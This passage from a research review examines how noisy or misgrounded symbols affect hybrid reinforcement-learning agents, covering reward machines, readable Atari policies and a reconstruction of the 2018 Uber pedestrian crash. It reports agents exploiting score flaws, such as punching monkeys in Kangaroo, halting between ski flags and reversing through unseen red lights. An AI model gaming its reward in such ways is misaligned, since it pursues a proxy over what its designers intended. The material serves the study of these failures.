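If u is the machine's current state and σ is the set of true concepts, the next state is δ(u, σ), where δ is a table that the engineers write. The reward depends only on the robot's position and the machine's state, so ordinary reinforcement learning works on the pair. The robot learns to look for gold in one machine state and head for the depot in the other.

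The reward machine corresponds to the rule β, and the labelling function gives the labels that a perfect classifier f would give. Most earlier work on reward machines let the agent use a perfect labelling function. Li and colleagues give the agent only a classifier's estimates. In the mine, they set these estimates by hand, assigning one pyrite cell a 0.6 probability of containing gold, the other 0.3, and each real gold cell at least 0.5.

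### Three ways to use a doubtful label

The agent now has to estimate the machine's state, and Li and colleagues compare three methods.

- **Likeliest label.** The agent treats each concept as true if its probability is at least 0.5, and moves the machine accordingly. If the robot digs in the 0.6 cell, it records that it has gold.
- **Independent updating.** The agent keeps a probability for each state of the machine, called its belief, and updates it as if the errors at different steps were independent.
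- **Direct prediction.** A network looks at everything the agent has observed and done so far and predicts the machine's state, without adding up separate labels. In the mine, a simpler fix stands in for the network: the belief changes only the first time the robot digs in a given cell.

Independent updating looks like the careful choice, since it keeps the doubt that the likeliest label throws away. The new belief in a state u is the sum, over every old state u′ and every label set σ for which δ(u′, σ) = u, of

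(old belief in u′) × (probability of σ).

In the mine this reduces to a single number b, the belief that the robot has gold. A dig in a cell with probability p changes it to b + (1 − b)p. If the robot starts at zero and digs in the cell with p = 0.3, its belief is 0.3 after one dig and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 after two. After k digs it is

1 − 0.7ᵏ,

which comes to 0.97 after ten.

The correct figure is 0.3 however often the robot digs. Every dig in one cell yields the same mineral, so later digs provide no new information. The cell contains pyrite, but the robot doesn't know that. The formula would be right for ten different cells, each with an independent 30% chance of gold. Two detectors trained to recognise people from the same pictures pose a similar problem.

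A better classifier doesn't always fix this. Li and colleagues prove that when the agent can't observe everything relevant, using the likeliest label or independent updating can give a wrong belief even with the best possible classifier, whereas direct prediction can always give the right one. Their proof uses an abstract example, but the mine can illustrate it. Suppose the robot digs up a lump that has a 50% chance of being gold, then sees in better light that it is pyrite. Its belief that it has gold should drop to zero. But the machine has no transition from "has gold" back to "no gold yet", so independent updating can't lower the belief below 0.5.

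### What the agents learned to do

The other three tasks are larger, and the agents observe them through images or sensors. For each task, Li and colleagues recorded 2,000 episodes of an agent acting at random, labelled every step with the true concepts and the true state of the machine, and trained the classifiers on this data.

In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and bring it home, passing a junction with a traffic light. It can drive forwards or backwards, wait or make a U-turn, but its camera only faces forwards. If it runs a red light, the machine records this and deducts a penalty when the agent gets home. In Kitchen, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house and must make sure that the dishes, the stove and the rubbish are dealt with before it leaves. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot can't see which are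 done until it enters the kitchen. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car must touch the pillar of the colour named in an instruction, avoid the other pillars, and then drive into a portal.

| Task | Likeliest label | Independent updating | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs up pyrite nearby and goes straight to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same cells, then goes to the depot | digs in several different cells first |
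| Traffic Light | reverses through the junction, even on red | faces the light and waits for green | faces the light and waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders around outside and leaves chores undone | enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | learns the task | learns the task | learns the task |

When the car reverses through the junction, it can't see the light. The light is usually red less than half the time, so the car records the most likely label, which is that it didn't run a red light. Reversing is also quicker than waiting. The agent with independent updating keeps some probability that it ran a red light, and it learned to turn round and wait.

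The results are reversed in the kitchen. While the robot is in the foyer, the classifier gives each chore a one-third probability of being done. Independent updating treats every step as another independent chance that a chore is done, so after t steps the belief that a given chore is done is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps that is 98% for each chore and about 95% for all three, although the correct probability for all three is still 1 in 27, or about 4%. Because the robot believes the kitchen is clean, it has no reason to enter.

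The error comes from the step that combines the classifier's outputs over time. The classifier and the reward machine are both correct, since one third is the right probability for someone standing in the foyer and the machine has no fault of its own. An engineer could test the classifier, read the machine, approve both and still miss the error.

Choosing the most likely label works well in the kitchen partly by luck. Each chore has only a one-third chance of being done already, so the robot assumes that all three still need doing. This is often false, but it sends the robot into the kitchen, where it can see which chores are done. At the junction, the same method gives "no violation" when the agent doesn't know whether there was one. The method's safety therefore depends on whether the probability assigned to an unknown fact is above or below 0.5, which the engineers may never have considered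 when they worded the concepts.

In Colour Matching, all three methods worked for a more encouraging reason. The classifiers were most uncertain when the car was near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched, and the agents could reduce that uncertainty by driving closer. Unlike a planner that picks among routes labelled "empty", which makes its classifier's misses more concentrated in the routes it chooses, these agents could steer towards situations where their labels were reliable, and their correct training rewards gave them an incentive to do so.

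### Blind spots without unfamiliar conditions

The true labels determined every reward during training, which limits what these experiments show. The car lost points when it reversed through a red light, and the robot in the foyer earned nothing for the clean kitchen it wrongly detected. The household robot's planner acts directly on β(f(x)), whereas the policies in these experiments take the classifier's output as an input and learn from the true reward how to use it.

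Li and colleagues prove that the choice of classifier doesn't change which behaviour is best, because the agent can always work from its raw observations instead. The agents that reversed or loitered had therefore failed to find a better policy that was available. Li and colleagues trace the reversing to the method's inability to represent doubt about whether the car ran a red light. The delayed penalty probably contributed. It came only when the car reached home, and by then the car's record of the trip was the same whether the light had been red or green, so training had little to connect the penalty with.

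A classifier trained on random behaviour might fail simply because an agent that has learned a task visits different places from one that acts at random. To rule this out in Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li and colleagues kept retraining the classifiers on data that the policy itself collected. The agents still reversed and loitered, even with almost unlimited data and no shift between training and use.

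In these cases, the policies settle on behaviour whose faults their own grounding fails to detect. This isn't goal misgeneralisation as Langosco and colleagues or Shah and colleagues define it, because nothing changed between training and deployment. It is a milder problem for a developer, since the car reverses through the junction during training, where anyone watching can see it. The household robot, by contrast, passes every test in the office and fails only when it meets a resident on the floor.

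The car still behaves quite competently. It collects the package, gets home and never drives through a light it can see is red. "Don't cross on a visible red light" describes its behaviour better than the rule its engineers wrote. A blind spot can produce this behaviour even when the classifier is as good as the data allow, so a classifier that has learned the wrong meaning presumably could too. These experiments don't test that.

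### Predicting the machine's state

Direct prediction avoided all the bad behaviours in the table. In every task, it learned about as fast as an agent with access to the true labels and performed about as well by the end. It also predicted the reward machine's state more accurately than the other two methods on 100 further episodes of random behaviour per task. An agent with a memory but no reward machine made little progress on any of the tasks, so the reward machine was useful even when the labels were unreliable.

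The remedy has drawbacks, some of which Li and colleagues acknowledge. The network predicts one particular machine's states, so it needs training data for that task. If a transition is rare, such as running a red light in a town where few drivers do, there may be too few examples for the network to learn it, and the deployed agent could perform badly.

The most reliable of the three methods also makes the system less readable, because the network takes over a job that the written machine used to do. Someone who changes the machine, say by adding a fourth chore, would probably have to collect new data and retrain the network, whereas a classifier for "dishes done" would still be usable. If the network wrongly outputs "all chores done", an engineer can't necessarily trace the error to a wrong label. The version for Colour Matching is a compromise, since it predicts the individual concepts as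 a step towards predicting the state.

Li and colleagues also tried replacing the trained classifier in Traffic Light with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. They drew the scene as a grid and asked the model to name the colour of the agent's cell. With either the most likely label or independent updating, GPT-4o's labels predicted the machine's state nearly as well as those from a classifier trained on this task, and much better than those from an untrained network. This was an early sign that engineers might not need to train a labeller for every task. But naming a colour in a clean drawing is easy, and the test used recorded episodes, so no agent learned to drive with GPT-4o's labels. A stronger model also wouldn't have removed the incentive to reverse, because the light is out of the camera's view.

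### Labels that go wrong after training

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, mentions that an advantage of separate labels is that a learned labelling function can "in principle" be reused in a new environment or with a new reward machine, as long as the concepts stay the same. An engineer who takes the "human" classifier from the office to the care home relies on this. The 2024 experiments test the claim only in the small trial with GPT-4o, which had no training on the task.

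In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) trained agents with perfect labels and correct, hand-written reward machines until the agents succeeded every time, and only then corrupted the labels. At each step, with a set probability, they removed one of the reported concepts or replaced it with a random one. They did not change the environment.

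The experiments used two small worlds in which the agent sees only the room it is in. In CookieWorld, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, and the agent must find it and eat it. In SymbolWorld, the agent starts by seeing a card suit and sometimes an arrow, which indicate which symbol to go to and in which room. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the right symbol and −1 for reaching a wrong one. The table shows the average success of ten agents in each world, over 1,000 episodes per agent.

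| Share of labels corrupted | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 84% | 99% |
| 30% | 61% | 97% |
| 50% | 45% | 93% |

CookieWorld had the lower success rate, but its failures are closer to capability misgeneralisation than to goal misgeneralisation. In every failure, the agent lost track of the task, made no progress and ran out of time after 500 steps.

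In SymbolWorld, the agents failed only by going to a wrong symbol. At 30% corruption, they reached a wrong symbol about as quickly as the right one, in an average of 20.6 steps compared with 20.5. Nodari and Cerutti explain that the machine has a separate branch for each possible target, and the first label decides which branch it enters. If the corruption changes "clubs" to "spades" at that step, the machine enters the branch for spades. The agent then acts "in pursuit of the wrong objective", even if all later labels are correct.

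This case fits the general argument better than anything in the mine or the kitchen. The written machine is correct, the agent is competent, the labels become unreliable only after training, and a single wrong label gives the agent a different goal. This happens rarely because the corruption is random and has to hit the right concept at the right moment. A classifier that had learned the wrong meaning, and so read clubs as spades under the lighting of a new building, would send the agent to the wrong symbol every time the target was clubs. Random corruption therefore shows clearly what the failure would look like, but it is a poor guide to how often a misgeneralised classifier would cause it.

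The difference between the two worlds also shows that a classifier's error rate doesn't determine the harm. The same share of bad labels mostly produced aimless wandering under one machine and confident mistakes under the other. An engineer can find this danger before deployment by checking the machine for states where a single label commits the agent to a goal it can't revise. She could then require a second reading before the machine leaves such a state, although this would help mainly against random errors.

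### Learning the machine from noisy labels

The agents discussed so far all had a correct reward machine from the start. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2026) presents Prob-IRM, a system that has to learn the reward machine from noisy labels while it learns to act.

The system starts with an empty machine and collects episodes. Each episode is a sequence of probabilities, for example "coffee 0.65, office 0.01" at one step. The system draws ten definite versions of each sequence, setting every concept to true or false with the given probabilities, and marks each version as a success, a dead end or unfinished. A logic-learning program called ILASP then looks for the machine with the lowest total penalty. The penalty is higher the longer the machine's description is and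 the more versions it fails to explain. Versions that come up often carry more weight, so the program can ignore a rare one that is probably a sensor error. When the agent's belief at the end of its episodes disagrees too much with what happened, the system learns a new machine.

With this method, the only thing the agent must know for certain is when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because a person checks. Li and colleagues' direct prediction requires more, because its training data must include the true state of the machine at every step.

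Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on errands in a grid-shaped office and on a game in which the agent must touch moving balls of certain colours in a certain order. In the main tests, they made only the sensor for the first required event noisy, except in one task where they made two sensors noisy. When the noisy sensors were right 90% of the time, Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a perfect hand-written machine, though it took longer to learn. At 80%, it still did about as well on most tasks. An older method that ignores noise did well on most tasks with perfect labels but much worse with noisy ones.

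Agents did worse on longer tasks and with more realistic errors. At 80% reliability, they learned to visit up to three locations in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. A correct machine is hard to learn without some error-free examples, which become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. In another test, the researchers replaced the simulated sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 episodes of random behaviour. These had average F1 scores between 59 and 95 out of 100, and the classifier for cells the agent must never enter scored lowest. With these classifiers, even the agent with the perfect machine did not perform well, and Prob-IRM did slightly worse.

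Prob-IRM updates its beliefs independently, so it has the same error as in the mine example. Parac and colleagues give the example of a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time. Only 2 of the office's 108 cells have a coffee machine, so false alarms are about half as common as true ones, and a positive reading means there is only a 65% chance of coffee. If the agent then pushes against a wall for two more steps, staying in the same cell and getting the same reading, its belief rises to 88% and then to 96%, although it has learned nothing new.

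The error could do more damage here than in Li and colleagues' experiments, because Prob-IRM doesn't pay the agent according to the true labels. Apart from some extra guidance, the reward at each step is

(rise in the belief that the task has succeeded) − (rise in the belief that it has failed).

Suppose the mining robot learned from this reward with its original machine. It would receive 0.3 for digging once in the 0.3 cell and walking to the depot, but 0.97 for digging ten times in that cell before walking there, even though the lump is equally worthless in both cases. Training would reward this behaviour, which the true rewards in Li and colleagues' experiments at least discouraged.

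Parac and colleagues report that the problem had "minimal practical impact" in their experiments, but they didn't run a test to isolate it. One of their results suggests that accumulated belief can matter. When they made all the sensors for the coffee errand noisy, the learned machine performed better than the perfect one. The system ends an episode once the belief in a final state reaches 0.5. With the perfect machine, small probabilities of having finished added up and could end the episode too early. With the learned machine, this belief built up more slowly. So a rule that states the task correctly can do worse than a rule fitted to the errors in its symbols, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to write the rule once and improve the classifiers later.

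Learning the reward machine also brings back the problem that a written goal was supposed to solve. Suppose an agent has to fetch coffee and take it to the office, and can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine. Parac and colleagues explain that Prob-IRM would learn a reward machine with a single step, "reach the office", because that is the shortest one that explains every episode. This is the same problem as in CoinRun, with coffee in place of the coin. If someone opened another door to the office, an agent following this reward machine could arrive without coffee and count the task as done. A person who reads the reward machine can at least see that coffee is missing, which is an advantage over the CoinRun agent's network.

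## Game agents with readable policies on altered games

Researchers can use Atari video games to test how much it helps to be able to read what an agent has learned. They can train one agent on raw pixels and another on named objects, then alter the game and compare how much worse each one plays. Unlike the household robot, whose goal is written as a rule, these agents learn what to do from the game's score, and people can read only their concepts and the resulting policy.

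### From objects to a decision tree

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built game players called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). A SCoBot chooses each action in three steps:

1. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects with their properties, such as type, size, position and previous position. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the list includes the ball and the two paddles.
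2. Fixed formulas compute relations from that list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one of them.
3. A decision tree compares these numbers with thresholds, one after another, until it arrives at an action.

In a skiing game, for instance, the tree steers right when the horizontal distance between the skier and the left-hand flag exceeds 15 pixels.

Because trees are harder to train by trial and error than neural networks, Delfosse and colleagues first trained a small network on the relations and then fitted a tree to imitate it. The tree itself plays the game, so a person who reads it is reading the policy rather than an explanation produced afterwards.

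Making the policies readable reduced performance little in these tests. Before any human guidance, SCoBots matched or beat agents trained on pixels in eight of nine games and scored slightly lower in the ninth.

### The opponent's paddle

A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the agent's score is its points minus its opponent's. The SCoBots averaged 17.2, the pixel agents 16.4 and human players 14.6, so no problem was visible in the scores.

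In the position that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

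To check this reading of the tree, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it go on playing. Both the SCoBots and the pixel agents fell to about the level of random play, which scores −20.7 in the ordinary game. The pixel agents evidently had the same fault, although importance maps, the usual tool for inspecting them, had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible way to play Pong. An importance map highlights the parts of the image that influence a decision, so it can show that the opponent's paddle matters but not that the agent is using it in place of the ball.

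Hiding the opponent removes an input that the agent has always had, and an agent might fail for that reason alone. A milder change leaves the opponent visible but makes it stand still while the ball travels towards the agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried this on a pixel agent trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and its score fell from 18 to −15. The ball was still in full view and the opponent was easier to beat, so an agent that followed the ball should not have done worse.

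### Repairing the agents

To fix the problem, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects, along with colours and some other concepts they thought irrelevant, and trained new agents. These scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play when the opponent was invisible. They won with steep shots that were hard for the opponent to catch. Delfosse and colleagues also describe a narrower fix, deleting only the distance between the two paddles, but the agents they tested had the opponent removed entirely.

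A developer could do much the same for a pixel agent by painting over the opponent in every frame. But she would first have to suspect that the agent relied on the opponent, and the importance maps gave her no reason to. The tree helped most by showing the researchers which feature to vary in Pong, something they already knew in CoinRun.

Named objects also make it easier to add rewards. The table compares pixel agents with SCoBots before and after guidance, in which the researchers deleted concepts, added rewards or did both.

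| Game | Pixel agent | SCoBot, no guidance | SCoBot, guided | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and free her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so the unguided agents learned to do that. They came close to the human score without completing the level. The agents pursued exactly what the score rewarded, so the fault was in the specification. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, which took a few lines of code because "player" already had a position and a speed. The guided agents completed the level.

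A goal in readable terms can still be the wrong goal. In Skiing, for example, the researchers first added a reward based on the agent's distance from the flags, to encourage it to ski between them. The agent learned to stop between two flags and stay there. Adding a reward for speed got it moving again.

Guidance can also hurt performance. The Boxing score fell from 97 to 69 after the researchers deleted concepts, including the boxers' previous positions. Choosing what to delete requires knowing which concepts matter, and the researchers may have deleted one that did.

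SYMPOL, a method that Marton, Grams and colleagues introduced in 2024, also produced a policy with a readable fault. The method trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning, without a neural network to imitate. One of the trees showed that the agent had learned a single fixed route instead of how to find its goal. On a map that never changes, this policy can score as well as the intended one, so the score cannot reveal the fault.

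These cases are good evidence that a readable policy can help people find and repair a fault, but they don't show how often it will. In the SCoBot experiments, the researchers acted as the experts themselves, and the games had few objects and simple rules. The researchers also did not compare people who had a tree with people who had to look for the fault in some other way. Each repair required training a new agent, which took under six hours for Pong but would take much longer for a robot that learns in a real building.

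### When the agent must also find the objects

The main SCoBot experiments leave out the household robot's biggest problem, which is perceiving objects correctly. Their object lists came from OCAtari, a program that reads object positions from the game's memory and is almost never wrong. A household robot has no such record of where a resident is lying on the floor, so it must work that out from its sensors.

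Delfosse and colleagues tested imperfect extraction by making the extractor miss each object 5% of the time and adding random errors to the object's position, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. In every game but Kangaroo, agents trained under these conditions learned policies about as good as those learned without the errors. This is reassuring about random errors, but the test didn't include systematic ones, such as those of a classifier that has learned "upright figure" instead of "human". The agents also used neural networks to choose their actions, so the test doesn't show how well the trees would perform with imperfect extraction.

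A follow-up, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024), replaced the memory reader with learned perception. A network learns, without labels, to redraw each frame as a background plus a few separate objects, using motion between frames to help locate them. A clustering algorithm then sorts the objects into types. The researchers trained a neural policy on the result and converted the policy into if–then rules. For each combination, the table gives the best average score among the four set-ups they tried.

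| Policy and source of objects | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, true objects | 19.0 | 97.0 |
| Neural network, learned objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, true objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules, learned objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |

For policies written as rules, the best score with learned perception was less than a point below the best score with true objects in Pong, and about 39 points below it in Boxing. Each of these scores is an average over only five games, and other results varied widely, with rules using learned objects scoring from −7.6 to 14.4 in Pong. Converting a policy into rules can lower its score more than learned perception does. In one set-up with true objects, a neural policy's score fell from 17.0 to −15.8 when the researchers converted it into rules.

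In Skiing, the extractor labelled many trees on the slope as the player. Grandien and colleagues used that game only to test detection, but with these errors, a rule such as "steer right if the player is far from the left flag" would sometimes have used the distance from a tree, even though its wording was still clear.

In Pong, the extractor often missed the ball. This could make the opponent's paddle a more useful cue for the agent, as the flicker may have done for the SCoBots. Grandien and colleagues' scores come from the ordinary game, so they don't show whether the agent relied more on the paddle as a result. If it did, an investigator would find an accurate "opponent" symbol and a policy that gives it too much weight, even though the cause was poor detection of the ball. This possibility complicates the claim that a hybrid design confines each error to a named component.

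### Simplified games

To test whether Pong was an unusual case, Blüml and colleagues created HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on 33 Atari games, which they made by overwriting values in the games' memory. Most variations make the game easier or change only its appearance. If an agent does worse on an easier version, added difficulty can't explain the drop, so the agent has probably learned something other than the game.

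To check that the games had become easier, they recruited more than 120 people online and assigned each person one of 15 games. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, participants played the original and then a variation. On average, people did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. The clearest exception was MsPacman, where the variation changed the maze.

The agents mostly did worse on the altered games. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel agents lost more. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the PPO agent's score fell from 31 to 8 when the researchers stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they cleared the way to the joey by removing the monkeys and the falling coconuts, and the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to zero. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the agent could no longer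 earn points by punching monkeys, but the fruit and the joey were still worth points and it collected neither.

Object-based agents should be less sensitive to such changes, since they receive less irrelevant detail. The next table compares the PPO agent with one that Blüml and colleagues call "object masks", whose input shows the objects but not the background. Each entry gives the score in the original game, then in the variation.

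| Variation | Pixel agent | Object-mask agent |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing: agent's boxer turned red | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 216 → 99 |
| Boxing: boxers' positions switched | 99 → 57 | 94 → −53 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 |
| Fishing Derby: fish on different sides | 41 → −98 | 20 → 23 |

Changing colours ruined the pixel agent's play but did much less damage to the object-mask agent's. Switching the boxers' positions or stopping the cars hurt the object-mask agent more. Fishing Derby showed the opposite pattern, so this is only a tendency. It still matches Blüml and colleagues' conclusion from all their object-based agents that representing the game as objects protects well against changes in appearance but poorly against most changes in how the game plays.

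The protection against changes of appearance is also partly a product of the test. The object-based agents got their objects from OCAtari, which finds a red boxer in the game's memory as easily as a white one, so the change of colour could not mislead their perception. A learned extractor might fail to recognise the red boxer, and the advantage could then shrink or vanish. These results are best understood as an estimate of how much near-perfect grounding would help. It would help a good deal with changes in appearance but much less with changes in how the world works.

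SCoBots, the agents with readable trees, had the smallest overall performance drop of any agent in the study, at 20%. Their performance fell by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But they were still among the object-based agents that lost heavily on most changes to gameplay.

Readability alone may not explain these results. IMPALA, which reads raw pixels, lost performance on the variations but still averaged above the level of expert human players. When the Pong opponent stood still, IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, so it must have relied on the opponent's paddle far less than the PPO agent did. IMPALA used a larger network and a different training method, and it largely avoided the fault that the tree revealed, though it also played ordinary Pong less well. The agents came from several research groups and differed in many ways besides readability. For example, some of the object-based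 agents had trained for only a fifth as long as the pixel agents.

### Correct symbols and a wrong policy

Misgeneralisation can return to a system with readable symbols by routes other than grounding, which is where the general argument about hybrid systems places the risk. In Pong, f, the classifier that grounds the symbols, was practically perfect. The SCoBot correctly identified and located the ball and both paddles, but it still failed when the opponent's behaviour changed.

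The reason is the same as for classifiers, but here it applies to the policy π that the agent learns over its symbols. The agent's action is π(f(x)). In ordinary Pong, "stay level with the ball" and "stay level with the opponent" produce nearly the same moves, so the training games cannot determine which policy the agent learns. The two policies produce different moves once the opponent stops following the ball.

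This failure could also be read as a grounding failure. Blüml and colleagues write that the pixel agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball. On that description, the agent has something like a concept of the ball's height but has attached it to the wrong object. It may be impossible to tell whether that description is right for a pixel agent. It is easier to tell for a SCoBot, because the ball's true height was on the list under its own name and the tree made little use of it, so no improvement to the extractor would have repaired the policy.

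It is less clear whether the Pong agents have a wrong goal or merely play badly. Delfosse and colleagues call the fault goal misalignment and compare it to CoinRun. But the CoinRun agent still dodges enemies and finishes the level, whereas a Pong agent that stays level with a motionless paddle while the ball goes past does not look very capable. Staying level with the opponent is still a recognisable goal, which is what Langosco and colleagues' definition requires, provided that it predicts the agent's movements better than assuming the agent has no goal. Shah and colleagues' test is whether engineers could quickly tune the agent to play properly. The published repair doesn't settle that, because it involved retraining the agent from scratch.

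The household robot is safe from this fault as long as engineers write its rule by hand and a planner applies it exactly. Many hybrid systems don't meet these conditions. The agents with reward machines, for example, learned their policies by trial and error, because writing out every move would take too much work.

Suppose the household robot also learned this way, from a penalty each time it entered a space occupied by a human, and had perfect symbols for "human in the space ahead" and "hallway light on". In the office, motion sensors switch the light on whenever someone is in the hallway, so the robot could avoid every penalty by stopping when the light is on. If it learned that rule and was moved to a care home where a resident had fallen in a dark hallway, it would correctly register "human in the space ahead" as true and "hallway light on" as false, and it would drive on because the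 light was off.

A readable policy would give the engineers a good chance of catching this before the robot left the office, because the light would appear in the tree and the human would not. They would not have this advantage with a classifier that had learned "upright figure", because its mistake would not appear in the rule.

### Learning to reason with symbols

A policy can also fail because it cannot draw the right conclusions from its symbols. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, test the assumption that once a network has learned its symbols, the ability to combine them in new ways follows. They used pictures of number puzzles such as Sudoku and compared three models, all based on Logic Tensor Networks:

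- a "grounding-only" model, which goes from the picture to the finished solution in one step,
- a full model, which revises its solution over many steps and learns from its errors at each of them, and
- a "reasoning-only" model, which works like the full one but receives the true digits instead of a picture.

Both models that took pictures as input learned to recognise the training digits with about 95% accuracy. The table shows their results on types of puzzles that were not in the training data.

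| New element | Grounding-only | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Digits absent from training | 8% | 62% |
| Arithmetic rules added to the puzzle | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles that need long chains of deduction | 4% | 36% |

Shahid and Rothe give overall figures of 11.3% and 51.2%, and conclude that grounding is necessary but not sufficient.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it less directly than the models' labels suggest. The grounding-only model learned from finished solutions rather than labelled digits, as the driving model learned from "stop" and "go", so the experiment does not test a model that was taught its symbols well but not trained to use them. The grounding-only model also differs from the full model in two ways at once, since it lacks both the repeated steps and the feedback on them.

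Both models misread nearly all of the new digits, so that test is a poor example of correct symbols with faulty reasoning. The full model's behaviour is closer to a reasoning shortcut. It could still solve puzzles because its internal representations of, say, 7 and 8 were different enough for it to distinguish the two digits, whatever labels it gave them.

The hard puzzles are the best evidence because their digits and basic rules were familiar, and only the length of the reasoning was new. Some failures may still have come from misread digits. If a model reads each digit correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 36% chance of reading all the digits correctly in a puzzle with 20 printed digits. But both models read the training digits about equally well, so misreading is unlikely to explain why one solved nine times as many puzzles as the other. All these failures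 are of capability, since a model that leaves a Sudoku unsolved isn't pursuing some other goal. They would not arise in a system that passed its symbols to an ordinary logic program, which follows a long chain of deductions as reliably as a short one.

Surprisingly, the reasoning-only model, which received perfect symbols, did worse than the full model, which had to read them from a picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.45 for satisfying the puzzle's constraints, compared with 0.76 for the full model, and it solved about eight fewer puzzles out of 50 on average. Shahid and Rothe suggest that learning from uncertain symbols makes the reasoning more robust, but they did not test this explanation. In Grandien and colleagues' games, by contrast, agents generally scored better when given the true objects.

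Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots agents lose performance when a learned extractor replaces the memory reader after training, and that they do better if they train with the learned extractor from the start. A policy will therefore probably be more robust if it is trained on the symbols it will receive in use, including the errors. As with Prob-IRM's learned reward machine, the policy may then perform better on symbols with those errors than on correct ones.

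## Two road accidents in which the software misread the situation

Researchers can change one thing at a time in games and grid worlds, but not in road accidents. Even so, investigators have reconstructed two accidents closely enough to show how the software classified a pedestrian and what it did as a result. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged another woman along a street in San Francisco.

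Both cars worked roughly like the household robot. One part of the software turned sensor data into labelled objects, another predicted where those objects would go, and a planner decided how to steer and brake. Neither company has published its full design, so outsiders only partly know which parts of the software were learned from examples and which were written by hand.

### Tempe: one pedestrian, several labels

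The fullest account of the Tempe accident is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. Late in the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software was travelling at about 45 mph, with an Uber operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead, where there was no crosswalk.

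The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that label and from the object's tracking history, the series of positions where the sensors had already detected it. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would usually get the goal of continuing along the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software assumed that they would stay where they were.

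The table shows how it labelled the woman, who was walking from the car's left to its right the whole time.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
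| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly in its path |

The sensors tracked her until the crash, but the software never used her positions to work out that she was crossing. Each time her label changed, the software was left without a history and, except after the last change, predicted that she would stand still. When a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the goal attached to that label led the software to predict that she would travel along the lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her as if she were a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds, it labelled her a bicycle again and, although it had no history, gave her a goal that put her in the car's path. It could no longer steer around her, and it registered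 an emergency.

The software then held back the brakes for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in an emergency, while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It said it wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. After the delay, the car would brake if the permitted braking could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make an impact less severe.

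The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had spent most of the previous six seconds looking down towards where she had put her phone. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

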